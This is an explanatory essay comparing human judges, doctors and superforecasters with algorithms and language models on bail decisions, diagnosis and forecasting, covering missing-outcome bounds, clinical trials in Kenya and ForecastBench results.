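Every outcome in step 3 is on record because the lenient judges released all 900 defendants. In the real data, stricter judges seemed to draw their extra detainees from across the whole range of risk instead of jailing the riskiest defendants first. If they had used the program's ranking, they could have prevented 75.8% more missed court dates with the same number of extra jailings, or prevented the same number of missed dates with 48.2% as many extra jailings.

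To simulate a program that makes every decision, the researchers also had to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved, which they did from released defendants with similar files. These are the best cases they report, converted to 1,000 defendants:

| | People jailed | People who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 264 | 112 |
| Program, jailing as many people | 264 | 84 |
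| Program, with as many missed dates | 153 | 112 |

That is a 24.7% cut in missed dates or a 41.9% cut in jailing. The comparison of lenient and strict judges is better evidence than this simulation because it uses real outcomes. The simulation addresses the more interesting question, but part of its result depends on an assumption about people in jail.

### What judges want and what they know

A judge may have good reasons to depart from the program's ranking. She may worry more about violence than about missed court dates, or want to avoid jailing disproportionate numbers of black defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues checked several such goals. They found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and found that a program could achieve gains while reducing racial disparities in jailing. But they couldn't check everything a judge might value. For example, a judge may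 correctly predict that a defendant is risky and still release him because he has small children at home.

A judge may also know something that isn't in the file. In Meehl's 1954 example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. However, people can find such exceptions too often. The comparison between lenient and strict judges partly addresses the problem of information missing from the file, because the lenient judges had met all 900 people and chosen to release them. The comparison could still mislead if lenient judges were better than strict ones at assessing defendants in person.

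The economist Ashesh Rambachan designed a test that allows for private information. ScienceBlog describes how he applied it to the same 758,027 New York decisions. The logic is easiest to follow with invented numbers:

- Lenient judges release 90 of every 100 first-time defendants, and 9 of the 90 miss court. Even if the other 10 would all have missed it, no more than 19 in 100 first-time defendants would.
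- A strict judge with similar cases releases 60 of every 100, and 5 miss court. So at most 19 − 5 = 14 of the 40 she jails would have missed it, which is 35%.
- Of the repeat defendants she releases, 45% miss court.

She is therefore releasing people who are riskier, on average, than people she jails. Private information can't explain this, because if she used it to jail everyone above some level of risk, the people she jailed in one group would be at least as risky as the people she released in another. The test assumes that she applies the same level to both groups. Rambachan let the level vary with some characteristics, such as race, but not with all.

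Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes Rambachan's finding that the decisions of at least 32% of the judges "are inconsistent with expected utility maximization". The version of the study published in an economics journal in 2024 puts the share at 20% or more. Both figures are minimums, because the test only catches judges whose choices couldn't be justified by any assumption about how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. These judges' errors were systematic, not just random. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, point out that this kind of prediction is enormously difficult for people, even experienced judges.

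### Judges who override the algorithm

In practice, courts show the judge a risk score and let her override it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first to do this. It compares each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, so that being stricter or more lenient doesn't by itself count against a judge.

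Overrides raised misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so they seem to have done better because of how they used information that wasn't in the file. To check this, Angelova and colleagues modeled each group's release decisions using the information in the file. The skilled judges did better than the model of their decisions, which suggests that they really were spotting broken legs. The other judges did worse than their model, as one would expect if their extra information mostly added noise.

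Some of this noise appeared after a different defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence. The less skilled judges then became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants, with no detectable reduction in misconduct. They also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. In a survey, they placed far more importance than the skilled judges on demographic factors such as race, and less on mental health, drug problems and money.

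A court that could identify its best judges might let them override the algorithm and require the rest to follow it. But skilled and unskilled judges had similar demographics, politics and years of experience. The one notable difference was that far fewer of the skilled judges had worked in law enforcement. A court would probably have to measure each judge's results, which takes many cases.

The evidence from other courts is less favourable to algorithms. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examined the use of risk scores in sentencing for serious crimes. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores, but the study found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Part of the reason is that judges were lenient with young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. Many people would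 call that mercy rather than a prediction error. A simulated gain can therefore disappear when the judge has another goal.

In a field experiment, a judge received a pretrial risk score in randomly selected cases only. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed the results and found that the score did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score or a large language model would have made them less accurate. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) praises their methods for dealing with selective labels. These findings don't refute the New York study, because the score was a simple points system and the setting was different. But a court can't assume that an algorithm it buys will match one that researchers built from hundreds of thousands of local cases.

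### What the missing outcomes hide

All of these studies have to deal with defendants whose outcomes nobody observed. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025, last revised May 2026) argue that such gaps limit any reasoner, human or machine. They call this an identification problem, meaning uncertainty that more data of the same kind can't reduce.

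Their basic result applies directly to bail. Suppose judges detain 30% of defendants, and 20% of those they release fail to appear. How many would fail if judges released everyone? The released defendants contribute 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The detained 30% contribute nothing if all of them would have come to court, and 0.30 if none would have. So

0.14 ≤ failure rate if everyone went free ≤ 0.14 + 0.30 = 0.44

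The true figure is between 14% and 44%. The interval is 30 points wide because judges detained 30% of defendants, and neither more cases nor a faster computer would narrow it.

Dominitz and Manski use the example of election polls, where far more of the data is missing. In May 2024, 54.4% of the people who answered one poll supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of those contacted had answered. Without any assumptions about the people who didn't answer, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

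Analysts usually escape such intervals by assuming that data are missing at random, meaning that the people they can't observe resemble the ones they can. In the bail example, this turns 14–44% into exactly 20%. But judges try to detain the riskier defendants, so the assumption is hard to believe. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" states the trade-off: stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less trust. A weaker assumption might be that detained defendants would fail at least as often as released ones, but by no more than 20 points. Their failure rate then lies between 20% and 40%, and the overall rate between

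0.14 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 20% and 0.14 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 26%

An interval also makes it unclear what the ideal decision is. Suppose a court counts a missed date as a loss of 1 and jailing someone as a loss of 0.3. For some group of defendants, it knows only that between 10% and 45% would miss court, and it must treat the whole group alike. Decision theorists have several rules for such cases:

- Maximin picks the action with the least bad worst case. Releasing the group could cost 0.45 per person and jailing it costs 0.3, so the court jails.
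- Minimax regret picks the action that could fall short of the best one by the least. Releasing falls short by at most 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.15, and jailing by at most 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the court releases.
- Expected utility needs a probability for each possible failure rate. If every rate in the interval is equally likely, releasing costs 0.275 on average, so the court releases. Someone who thinks the higher rates more likely could reasonably jail.

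A computer can apply any of these rules instantly, but Dominitz and Manski stress that decision theorists disagree about which one to use, and the data can't resolve that disagreement.

### What could narrow the interval

Only a different kind of data or a believable assumption can narrow the interval. In the New York study, lenient judges provided such data. Suppose another judge, with similar cases, releases 90% of defendants and 22% of those fail. The overall failure rate must then be between 0.9 × 0.22 = 19.8% and 29.8%. Since both judges' defendants come from the same population, this range applies to both, and the uncertainty falls from 30 percentage points to 10.

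Angelova and colleagues go further by extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone. If the failure rate is 20% for judges who release 70% of defendants, 21% for those who release 80%, and 22% for those who release 90%, a straight line gives an estimate of 23% for that judge. Nobody has observed such a judge, so the estimate assumes that the trend continues, but this is easier to defend than the claim that detained and released defendants are alike. The researchers found similar results with several methods of extrapolation.

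A court could learn more from an experiment in which it released a random sample of the people it was about to jail. If 1,000 such defendants went free and 30% missed court, the rate if the whole group were released would probably be between 27% and 33%. Courts may refuse to release people they consider dangerous for an experiment. They could start with borderline cases, where judges already disagree, but the results would not show how often the excluded defendants would miss court.

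Dominitz and Manski doubt that machines will be better than people at finding believable assumptions. In the published machine-learning research they reviewed, most methods assume that data are missing at random, and either delete incomplete records or fill the gaps with made-up values. They found no work that reported intervals instead. They also object to the common belief that the assumption becomes safe once a program has enough variables about each person, because it may hold for a short list of variables but fail when more are added. They worry that people will trust programs with huge datasets and forget that some data are still missing.

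Their mathematics is sound and applies to people as much as to machines. Their forecast about machines is less well supported, because they didn't test whether any AI system could find a natural experiment or propose a weaker assumption. They also concede that AI may someday find an approach that people can't now imagine. Economists knew how courts assign cases, which led them to notice that they could use lenient judges' cases to fill in missing outcomes. A machine with the same knowledge might be able to make similar discoveries, but it would still need a court's permission and several months to run the experiment.

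The missing outcomes mainly make it harder to estimate how much decisions would improve if a program made all of them. They matter less for showing that the program chooses better than strict judges among defendants whom lenient judges released, because that comparison doesn't require the failure rate of every jailed defendant.

### How predictable individual people are

Even with every outcome on record, there may be a low limit on how accurately anyone can predict one person's life. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. They gave 160 research teams thousands of facts about each of some 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job.

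Their score was R², the share of squared error that a prediction removes compared with giving everyone the average:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the prediction ÷ squared error of guessing the average)

The best entries reached an R² of about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 leaves 80% of the squared error, so the typical error shrinks by 1 − √0.8, or about 11%. An R² of 0.05 shrinks it by less than 3%. A simple formula with four predictors did almost as well as the best machine-learning entries.

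These scores don't set an upper limit on accuracy, because four thousand families is a small sample for methods that learn from examples, and the surveys may have missed facts that mattered. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. Some of the causes were things the surveys hadn't measured, and others were events that happened after the last survey. In their 2024 paper, they concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to remain hard to predict, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

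*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* discusses an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, who showed 400 people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants. Each person predicted, for each of 50 defendants, whether they would commit another crime within two years. People were right 62% of the time, and the COMPAS algorithm was right 65% of the time. The results may have been so close because both were near the highest accuracy possible. But in the paper's follow-up study, algorithms were more accurate than people on other datasets. The difference was especially large when people weren't told after each prediction whether they had been right, and judges rarely get such immediate feedback.

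An algorithm can be useful even when the best achievable accuracy is low. A court handles thousands of cases, so it can gain a lot by jailing the right 1% even if it remains unsure about each person. But the best achievable result affects how good the algorithm looks. In the New York simulation, the algorithm reduced missed court dates from 112 to 84 per 1,000 defendants. Compared with a perfect score of zero, it removed 28 ÷ 112 = 25% of the judges' shortfall. If the best anyone could do with the available information were 70 missed dates, it would have removed 28 ÷ 42 = 67%.

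## Medical decisions: doctors compared with models

Doctors have to work out what is wrong with a patient and then decide which tests or treatments to give. Most comparisons of doctors with AI measure only how often each names the right disease, but either can diagnose correctly and still choose a poor test or treatment.

Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department with chest discomfort. He has a 90% chance of acid reflux and a 4% chance of a blocked heart artery. The best diagnosis is reflux, but he may still need a heart test. Leaving aside false results, a test is worth doing when

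probability of the disease × benefit of treating it > cost of the test

where the cost includes risk and discomfort as well as money. If treating a blockage is worth 100 units to him and the test costs 3, the expected benefit is 0.04 × 100 = 4, so he should have it. A doctor who says "reflux" and sends him home has probably made the right diagnosis, but she has made the wrong decision.

### Whom doctors test for heart attacks

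Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, examined how doctors decide whether to test for blocked heart arteries, using 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. In the definitive test, doctors thread an instrument into the arteries of the heart. This costs tens of thousands of dollars and carries a risk of stroke and kidney failure. A stress test, often on a treadmill, is cheaper and safer, but a patient who fails it still needs the invasive test. Doctors ordered at least one of these tests in 3% of visits. Of the patients they tested, 14.6% later had a blockage opened or bypassed.

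The researchers trained a program on most of the patients, using 16,405 facts available at the start of each visit, to predict which tests would lead to treatment. They then applied it to the rest. They used its disagreements with doctors to find groups of patients whom the doctors might have misjudged, and checked what had happened to those patients rather than assuming that the program was right.

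Over-testing was easier to establish, because every tested patient has a result. The cost of saving a year of life depended heavily on the patient's predicted risk:

| Tested patients | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Lowest-risk fifth | $1,352,466 |
| Second-lowest fifth | $318,603 |
| Highest-risk fifth | $46,017 |
| All tested patients | $89,714 |

A common limit on the cost of a treatment is $150,000 per year of life it adds. By that standard, testing looks worthwhile on average, but 62% of the tests were not worth doing.

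Under-testing is harder to measure because nobody knows what the test would have shown, just as nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest-risk group. If the program's predictions held for the untested high-risk patients, testing them would have found about 2,700 more blockages, compared with the 266 that doctors found in the same sample. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider that estimate implausible. Doctors had information that the program lacked, such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added ECGs to the program, its risk estimate fell for all of the riskiest untested patients who had one.

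They therefore looked at what happened to untested patients afterwards. This was possible because a patient can have a heart attack without having been tested, whereas a defendant in jail has no chance to miss court. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of death or a serious heart problem within 30 days is above 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all untested patients, but 8.3% among the riskiest 0.9% of them.

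Even among high-risk patients who hadn't had an ECG, the rate of serious problems was 4.3%. The researchers looked at this group to check whether doctors had recognised the danger but decided that the patients were too frail for treatment. An ECG is cheap, harmless and routine for anyone with suspected heart trouble, so doctors who had recognised the danger would probably have ordered one even for a frail patient.

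A natural experiment provides more direct evidence. Some shifts at the hospital tested more patients than others, partly depending on who was working at the triage desk. Patients on high-testing shifts did no better on average, but the high-risk patients among them did better. The researchers estimate that moving the riskiest fifth of patients to the quarter of shifts that tested most would cut their one-year death rate from 7.7% to 5.2%.

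That is a fall of about a third, which seems too large. Even on those shifts, doctors would test only about 32% of such patients, and treatment reduced death and illness by about 25% in the clinical trials that the study uses to value it. The benefit over no treatment could be greater, because those trials compared prompt treatment with alternatives such as delayed treatment, but the direction of the result is still more convincing than its size.

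The hospital seems to have done about the right number of tests but given most of them to the wrong patients. For every 1,000 tests, the study's estimates imply dropping about 620 and adding about 610 for patients whom doctors had missed. Payment for each test could explain the unnecessary tests but not the missing ones. Rewarding doctors for testing less could do harm, because doctors who test less also test fewer high-risk patients. The researchers found a similar pattern in 4.4 million visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. Their minimum estimate of under-testing there was much lower, however, at 18% of the number tested.

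### Too few clues

To find out why doctors made these errors, Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a series of formulas with different numbers of variables. The formula that best predicted which patients doctors would test used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted the test results used 224. The extra information in the longer formula helped predict who had a blockage, but not whom doctors tested.

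This looks like bounded rationality. Doctors gave mostly sensible weights to the clues they used, but neglected many weaker clues that together made a difference. Robyn Dawes and Paul Meehl had argued that experts go wrong by using rules that are too complicated, but the doctors' rules in this hospital seem to have been too simple. Gigerenzer's simple rules do best when examples are scarce, but here the program had thousands of tested patients to learn from. The figure of 49 shouldn't be taken literally, because many medical facts overlap and a formula can pick one in place of another.

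Doctors also put too much weight on chest pain, the textbook symptom of a heart attack. Patients who reported it were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same predicted risk.

The study compares the program with a strong human baseline, doctors at a highly ranked hospital who were making real decisions with more information than the program had. But it is better evidence that doctors make mistakes than that the program should replace them, because a hospital that tested everyone the program rated as high-risk would test many people whom doctors had good reason not to test.

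### Microsoft's test on difficult cases

Studies of diagnosis usually give a doctor or model the whole case at once. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, made them gather the information themselves. This team at Microsoft used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes unusually difficult cases to teach doctors. Each test went like this:

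1. The doctor or model reads two or three sentences about the patient.
2. It asks questions and orders tests. A second language model, which has the full case file, supplies the answers and makes up plausible results for tests the file doesn't mention.
3. Each round of questions costs $300, the price assigned to a visit, and each test has a price taken mainly from an American health system's list.
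4. When ready, it gives a single diagnosis, and another language model grades it against the published one.

Microsoft's own system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, another picks tests that would distinguish between them, and a third argues against the leading theory. The other two question expensive tests and check the panel's work. These were the results:

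| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, an OpenAI model | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, a later OpenAI model | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected that an antibiotic had made him ill, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked whether he had swallowed any sanitiser, used a blood test to confirm that he had, and spent $795.

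The comparison was not very fair to the doctors. All 21 were generalists with a median of 12 years' experience, who would normally refer such patients to specialists. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, partly because the answers were online. The doctors spent about 12 minutes on each case. They saw only the 56 newest cases, while the machines' figures cover all 304, but this didn't favour the machines, which tended to do better on the newest ones.

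If the highest possible score is 100%, MAI-DxO with a budget closed about 75% of the gap between the generalists' score and that maximum. For the best individual doctor, who scored 41%, it closed about 66% of the gap. A team of specialists with their usual reference works might have little or no gap to close, because such teams reached the published diagnoses.

Nori and colleagues also point out that none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint. A system that flags a possible rare disease in every patient could do well on these cases, but in an ordinary clinic it would be expensive and would frighten patients.

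### Real emergency patients

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used the records of 76 patients from an emergency department in Boston. They compared o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, with two senior doctors. Each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay, using only what the record contained by then. The table gives the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis or something very close to it:

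| | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival, after a nurse's assessment | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

With 76 patients, each percentage point represents less than one patient. The model's lead over the better doctor was nine patients on arrival and two on admission.

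This comparison was fairer than Microsoft's because the doctors had the same information as the model and the cases weren't chosen for their difficulty. But the doctors worked only from text, while a doctor at the bedside can see how ill someone looks. They were also specialists in internal medicine, not emergency doctors. Every patient was ill enough to be admitted, so the study doesn't show how well the model recognises people who can safely go home. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency doctors' main decisions are often more about how urgently to treat patients and where to send them than about the exact diagnosis.

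Doctors' scores vary widely between studies. *Performance evaluation of large language models* used 154 emergency patients at a Chinese hospital in 2025. Junior doctors named the main diagnosis correctly 77.5% of the time, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3, did so 90% of the time. *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* reports 92% for expert doctors and 97–99% for three versions of ChatGPT, and concludes there is no clear evidence that the models are better. The difference between the doctors' 20% in Microsoft's study and 92% in this one is due more to the cases than to the doctors.

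Brodeur and colleagues also used five written cases to test decisions about what to do next. An early version of o1 had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for doctors who could use their normal reference sources. The gap is large, but five cases are very few, and a long, thorough answer may earn more points on a marking scheme than a doctor's brief one. The model was not significantly better than doctors on another measure, the share of dangerous diagnoses included.

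Models have improved quickly at such decisions. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (Williams, Miao and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 emergency visits to test whether GPT-4-turbo could judge who needed admission, a scan or antibiotics. It was 8% less accurate than a doctor still in training. OpenAI has since released several generations of stronger models, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

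### Trials in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green light when it finds no concerns and a yellow light with advice. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must read it before continuing but can choose not to follow it.

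*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without the AI tool. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the paper's authors worked for Penda or OpenAI.

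*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at the same network, in which 103 clinical officers worked with or without AI Consult. Expert reviewers assessed a sample of 2,000 visits and judged the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate more often in the AI group. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher in that group. For example, if 70% of diagnoses had been appropriate without the tool, about 80% would have been appropriate with it.

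The main outcome was whether treatment failed within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0%). The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but 9% of the other group's. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the researchers estimated that the tool led to 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. So the trial did not establish any benefit to patients' health, but it could not rule out a modest one.

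Treatment failed for only about 20 in every 1,000 patients without the tool, and some of those failures would have happened even with perfect care, so there was little room for a large benefit. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

The notes may also have improved more than the care did, because a tool that reminds an officer to write more down can raise reviewers' ratings without changing what the patient receives. The trial found no significant difference in the correct use of antibiotics for fever, or in the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about $0.15 a patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model.

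Some patients may still have benefited a great deal. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed a clinician who credits the tool with a referral that led to a child's diagnosis. She says she would have missed the problem on any other day.

### Doctor and model together

When a model advises and a person decides, as in Kenya, much of the model's knowledge can go unused. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 50 generalist doctors worked on six written cases, with half of the doctors using GPT-4. According to a summary by Brodeur and colleagues, the median score was 74% for doctors with their usual sources, 76% for doctors with GPT-4, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 helped more in a later trial on choosing the next steps in a patient's care. Doctors scored 34% without it and 41% with it, about the same as the 42% that GPT-4 scored alone.

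An invented example shows how a doctor can lose the benefit of good advice. In 100 cases:

- the doctor and the model are both right in 70
- only the model is right in 20
- only the doctor is right in 5
- both are wrong in 5

The doctor alone scores 75 and the model 90. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would score 95. If the doctor sticks to her own answer in 60% of the disagreements, whoever is right, the pair scores 70 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 81. To beat the model, she would have to choose correctly in more than 20 of the 25 disagreements.

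Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 370 comparisons from 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024) reports that these losses were common in decision tasks, while combinations showed more promise in creative work. Combinations tended to produce gains when people alone outperformed the AI, and losses when the AI alone outperformed people. In an example from Clark (2024), *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, the AI was right 73% of the time at detecting fake reviews, and leaving the final decision to a person made the results worse.

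A doctor working with a model can do worse than the model alone and still do better than the doctor alone. In the example above, the pair scores 6 points higher than the doctor and 9 points lower than the model. A clinic that would never let a model decide by itself should care mainly about the 6-point gain.

The Kenyan studies show the same kind of partial gain. Officers made fewer errors with the tool, but neither study tested GPT-4o alone. In the randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them as at least mostly safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases, partly followed it in 57.3%, and ignored it in the rest. The experts considered 72% of these choices about whether to follow the advice unjustified. Judges who overrode a risk score had a similar problem.

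Better design can reduce the waste. Officers had to press a button to ask for advice from Penda's first version of the tool, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The later version ran automatically. Officers also seemed to learn from it. Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits that triggered a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35% over the study. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on such tools could instead erode clinicians' skills.

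### The ceiling in medicine

Nobody knows the best score that a doctor or model could reach on these tests, partly because the reference diagnoses may be wrong. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) explain in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier version of the Boston study, that two doctors set the answers by reading each patient's whole record, including later visits. The same two doctors then graded the lists of diagnoses without knowing who had written them. They initially gave the same grade only 54% of the time, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

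If 10% of the reference diagnoses are wrong, someone who always names the true disease will score about 90%. For diagnoses made at admission, o1 scored 81.6% and the better doctor scored 78.9%. o1 therefore closed 13% of the gap between the doctor's score and 100%, but 24% of the gap between the doctor's score and 90%. A model that makes the same mistakes as the doctors who set the reference diagnoses could score above 90%.

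Missing information also limits how accurate a diagnosis can be. The model o1 included the right diagnosis for 67% of patients on arrival and for 82% by admission, when their records contained examinations and test results. Better reasoning might have closed part of that gap, but probably not all of it. A model can recommend a missing test, as MAI-DxO does. Whether it should depends on the test's cost and how long the patient can wait.

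The right treatment also depends on what the patient wants. Suppose a second man has the same 4% chance of a blocked artery but dreads invasive procedures, so the burden of the heart test is 5 units for him instead of 3. The expected benefit is still 4, so he should not have the test. His medical record may be identical to the first man's, and a doctor or model that relied on it alone would give one of them the wrong advice.

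## Forecasting world events: people and machines against the limits of prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that trained people already predict world events about as well as possible. If they are right, machines can do only slightly better than trained people.

### The claim and its qualifications

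Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is a misleading guide to what machines can do. Computers dominate chess because it rewards fast calculation, and few real tasks do. In many other areas, they argue, much of the error is irreducible and "human performance is essentially near that limit". Their two examples are forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interest. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at either, but they don't estimate where the limit is.

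Some qualifications make the prediction harder to refute. It applies particularly to teams, and most of all to teams with simple automated tools, so a machine that beats one person working alone does not refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor are also unsure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time.

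That allowance could decide the matter. Suppose a forecaster says 90% for events that happen 80% of the time. Her Brier score, the mean squared error of her probabilities, averages

0.8 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.17

A forecast of 80% would have scored 0.16. A machine with no more information about the events could therefore win by 0.01 through better calibration alone, and it isn't clear that such a win would count against the claim.

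The prediction is also testable only if "simple automated tools" excludes the AI under test, because otherwise a person could copy the AI's answers and never lose to it.

### How ForecastBench works

The main public test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have ranked among the most accurate forecasters in large tournaments. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have learned the answers in training.

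Half of the questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from records such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting websites. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%.

People and machines have answered different questions, so FRI has to adjust for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the market's own squared error:

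adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

If the market says 30%, a forecaster says 20%, and the event doesn't happen, her squared error is 0.04 and the market's is 0.09, so she scores 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. A negative score means she beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so FRI estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them. Since March 2026 it has published the results as an index on which perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50.

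The human scores come from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered a set of questions once. About eight people answered each question, and FRI takes the median forecast. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. Each type makes up half of the overall score, so half of the human score depends on the 57 market questions.

### From GPT-4 to parity

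In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave difficulty-adjusted Brier scores of 0.131 for GPT-4 (released in 2023), 0.101 for GPT-4.5 (released in early 2025) and 0.081 for superforecasters. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would close the remaining gap of 0.020 in about 15 months. The institute's own extrapolation put parity with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. *The Future Belongs To Four-Year-Olds* (2026) describes a later version of the chart, in which the projected date was December 2026.

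Forecasters expected AI to take longer to beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a February 2026 survey that asked when this would happen. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

In April 2026, superforecasters still led AI systems on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. AI systems caught up on dataset questions in May. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI. This means that a gap as large as the one observed would arise about 41% of the time if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was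 also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

July was about four months earlier than the institute's central estimate and well within its interval. The comparison isn't exact, because the trend line tracked general-purpose models while Cassi's system adds its own research steps. With these p-values, the data can't distinguish the best systems from the superforecasters, which could be because they are equally good or because there are too few questions to tell. The Forecasting Research Institute says the results fit parity better than they fit a lead for the machines.

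### A baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied the same month in *Not So Fast*. The company objected that AI systems keep improving while the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024. The institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and has planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

The human index also fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August without anyone making a new forecast, because the difficulty adjustment changed as new questions entered the pool. Cassi's August score of 76.6 beats the superforecasters' score on the same day, but it cannot be meaningfully compared with their April score.

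The other complaint about the baseline bears directly on the 2025 claim. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says that the superforecasters answered many questions under severe time pressure and did not work in teams. Good Judgment cites experiments in which teams consistently beat individuals. A basic order from the company uses at least 16 superforecasters, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives. But a reader of the institute's October 2025 update objected that it compared a single model with the median of several people. Combining forecasts usually helps, so the human baseline is probably better than a typical superforecaster working alone but worse than a proper team.

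Many of the questions are also not about geopolitics. Even the market questions include whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

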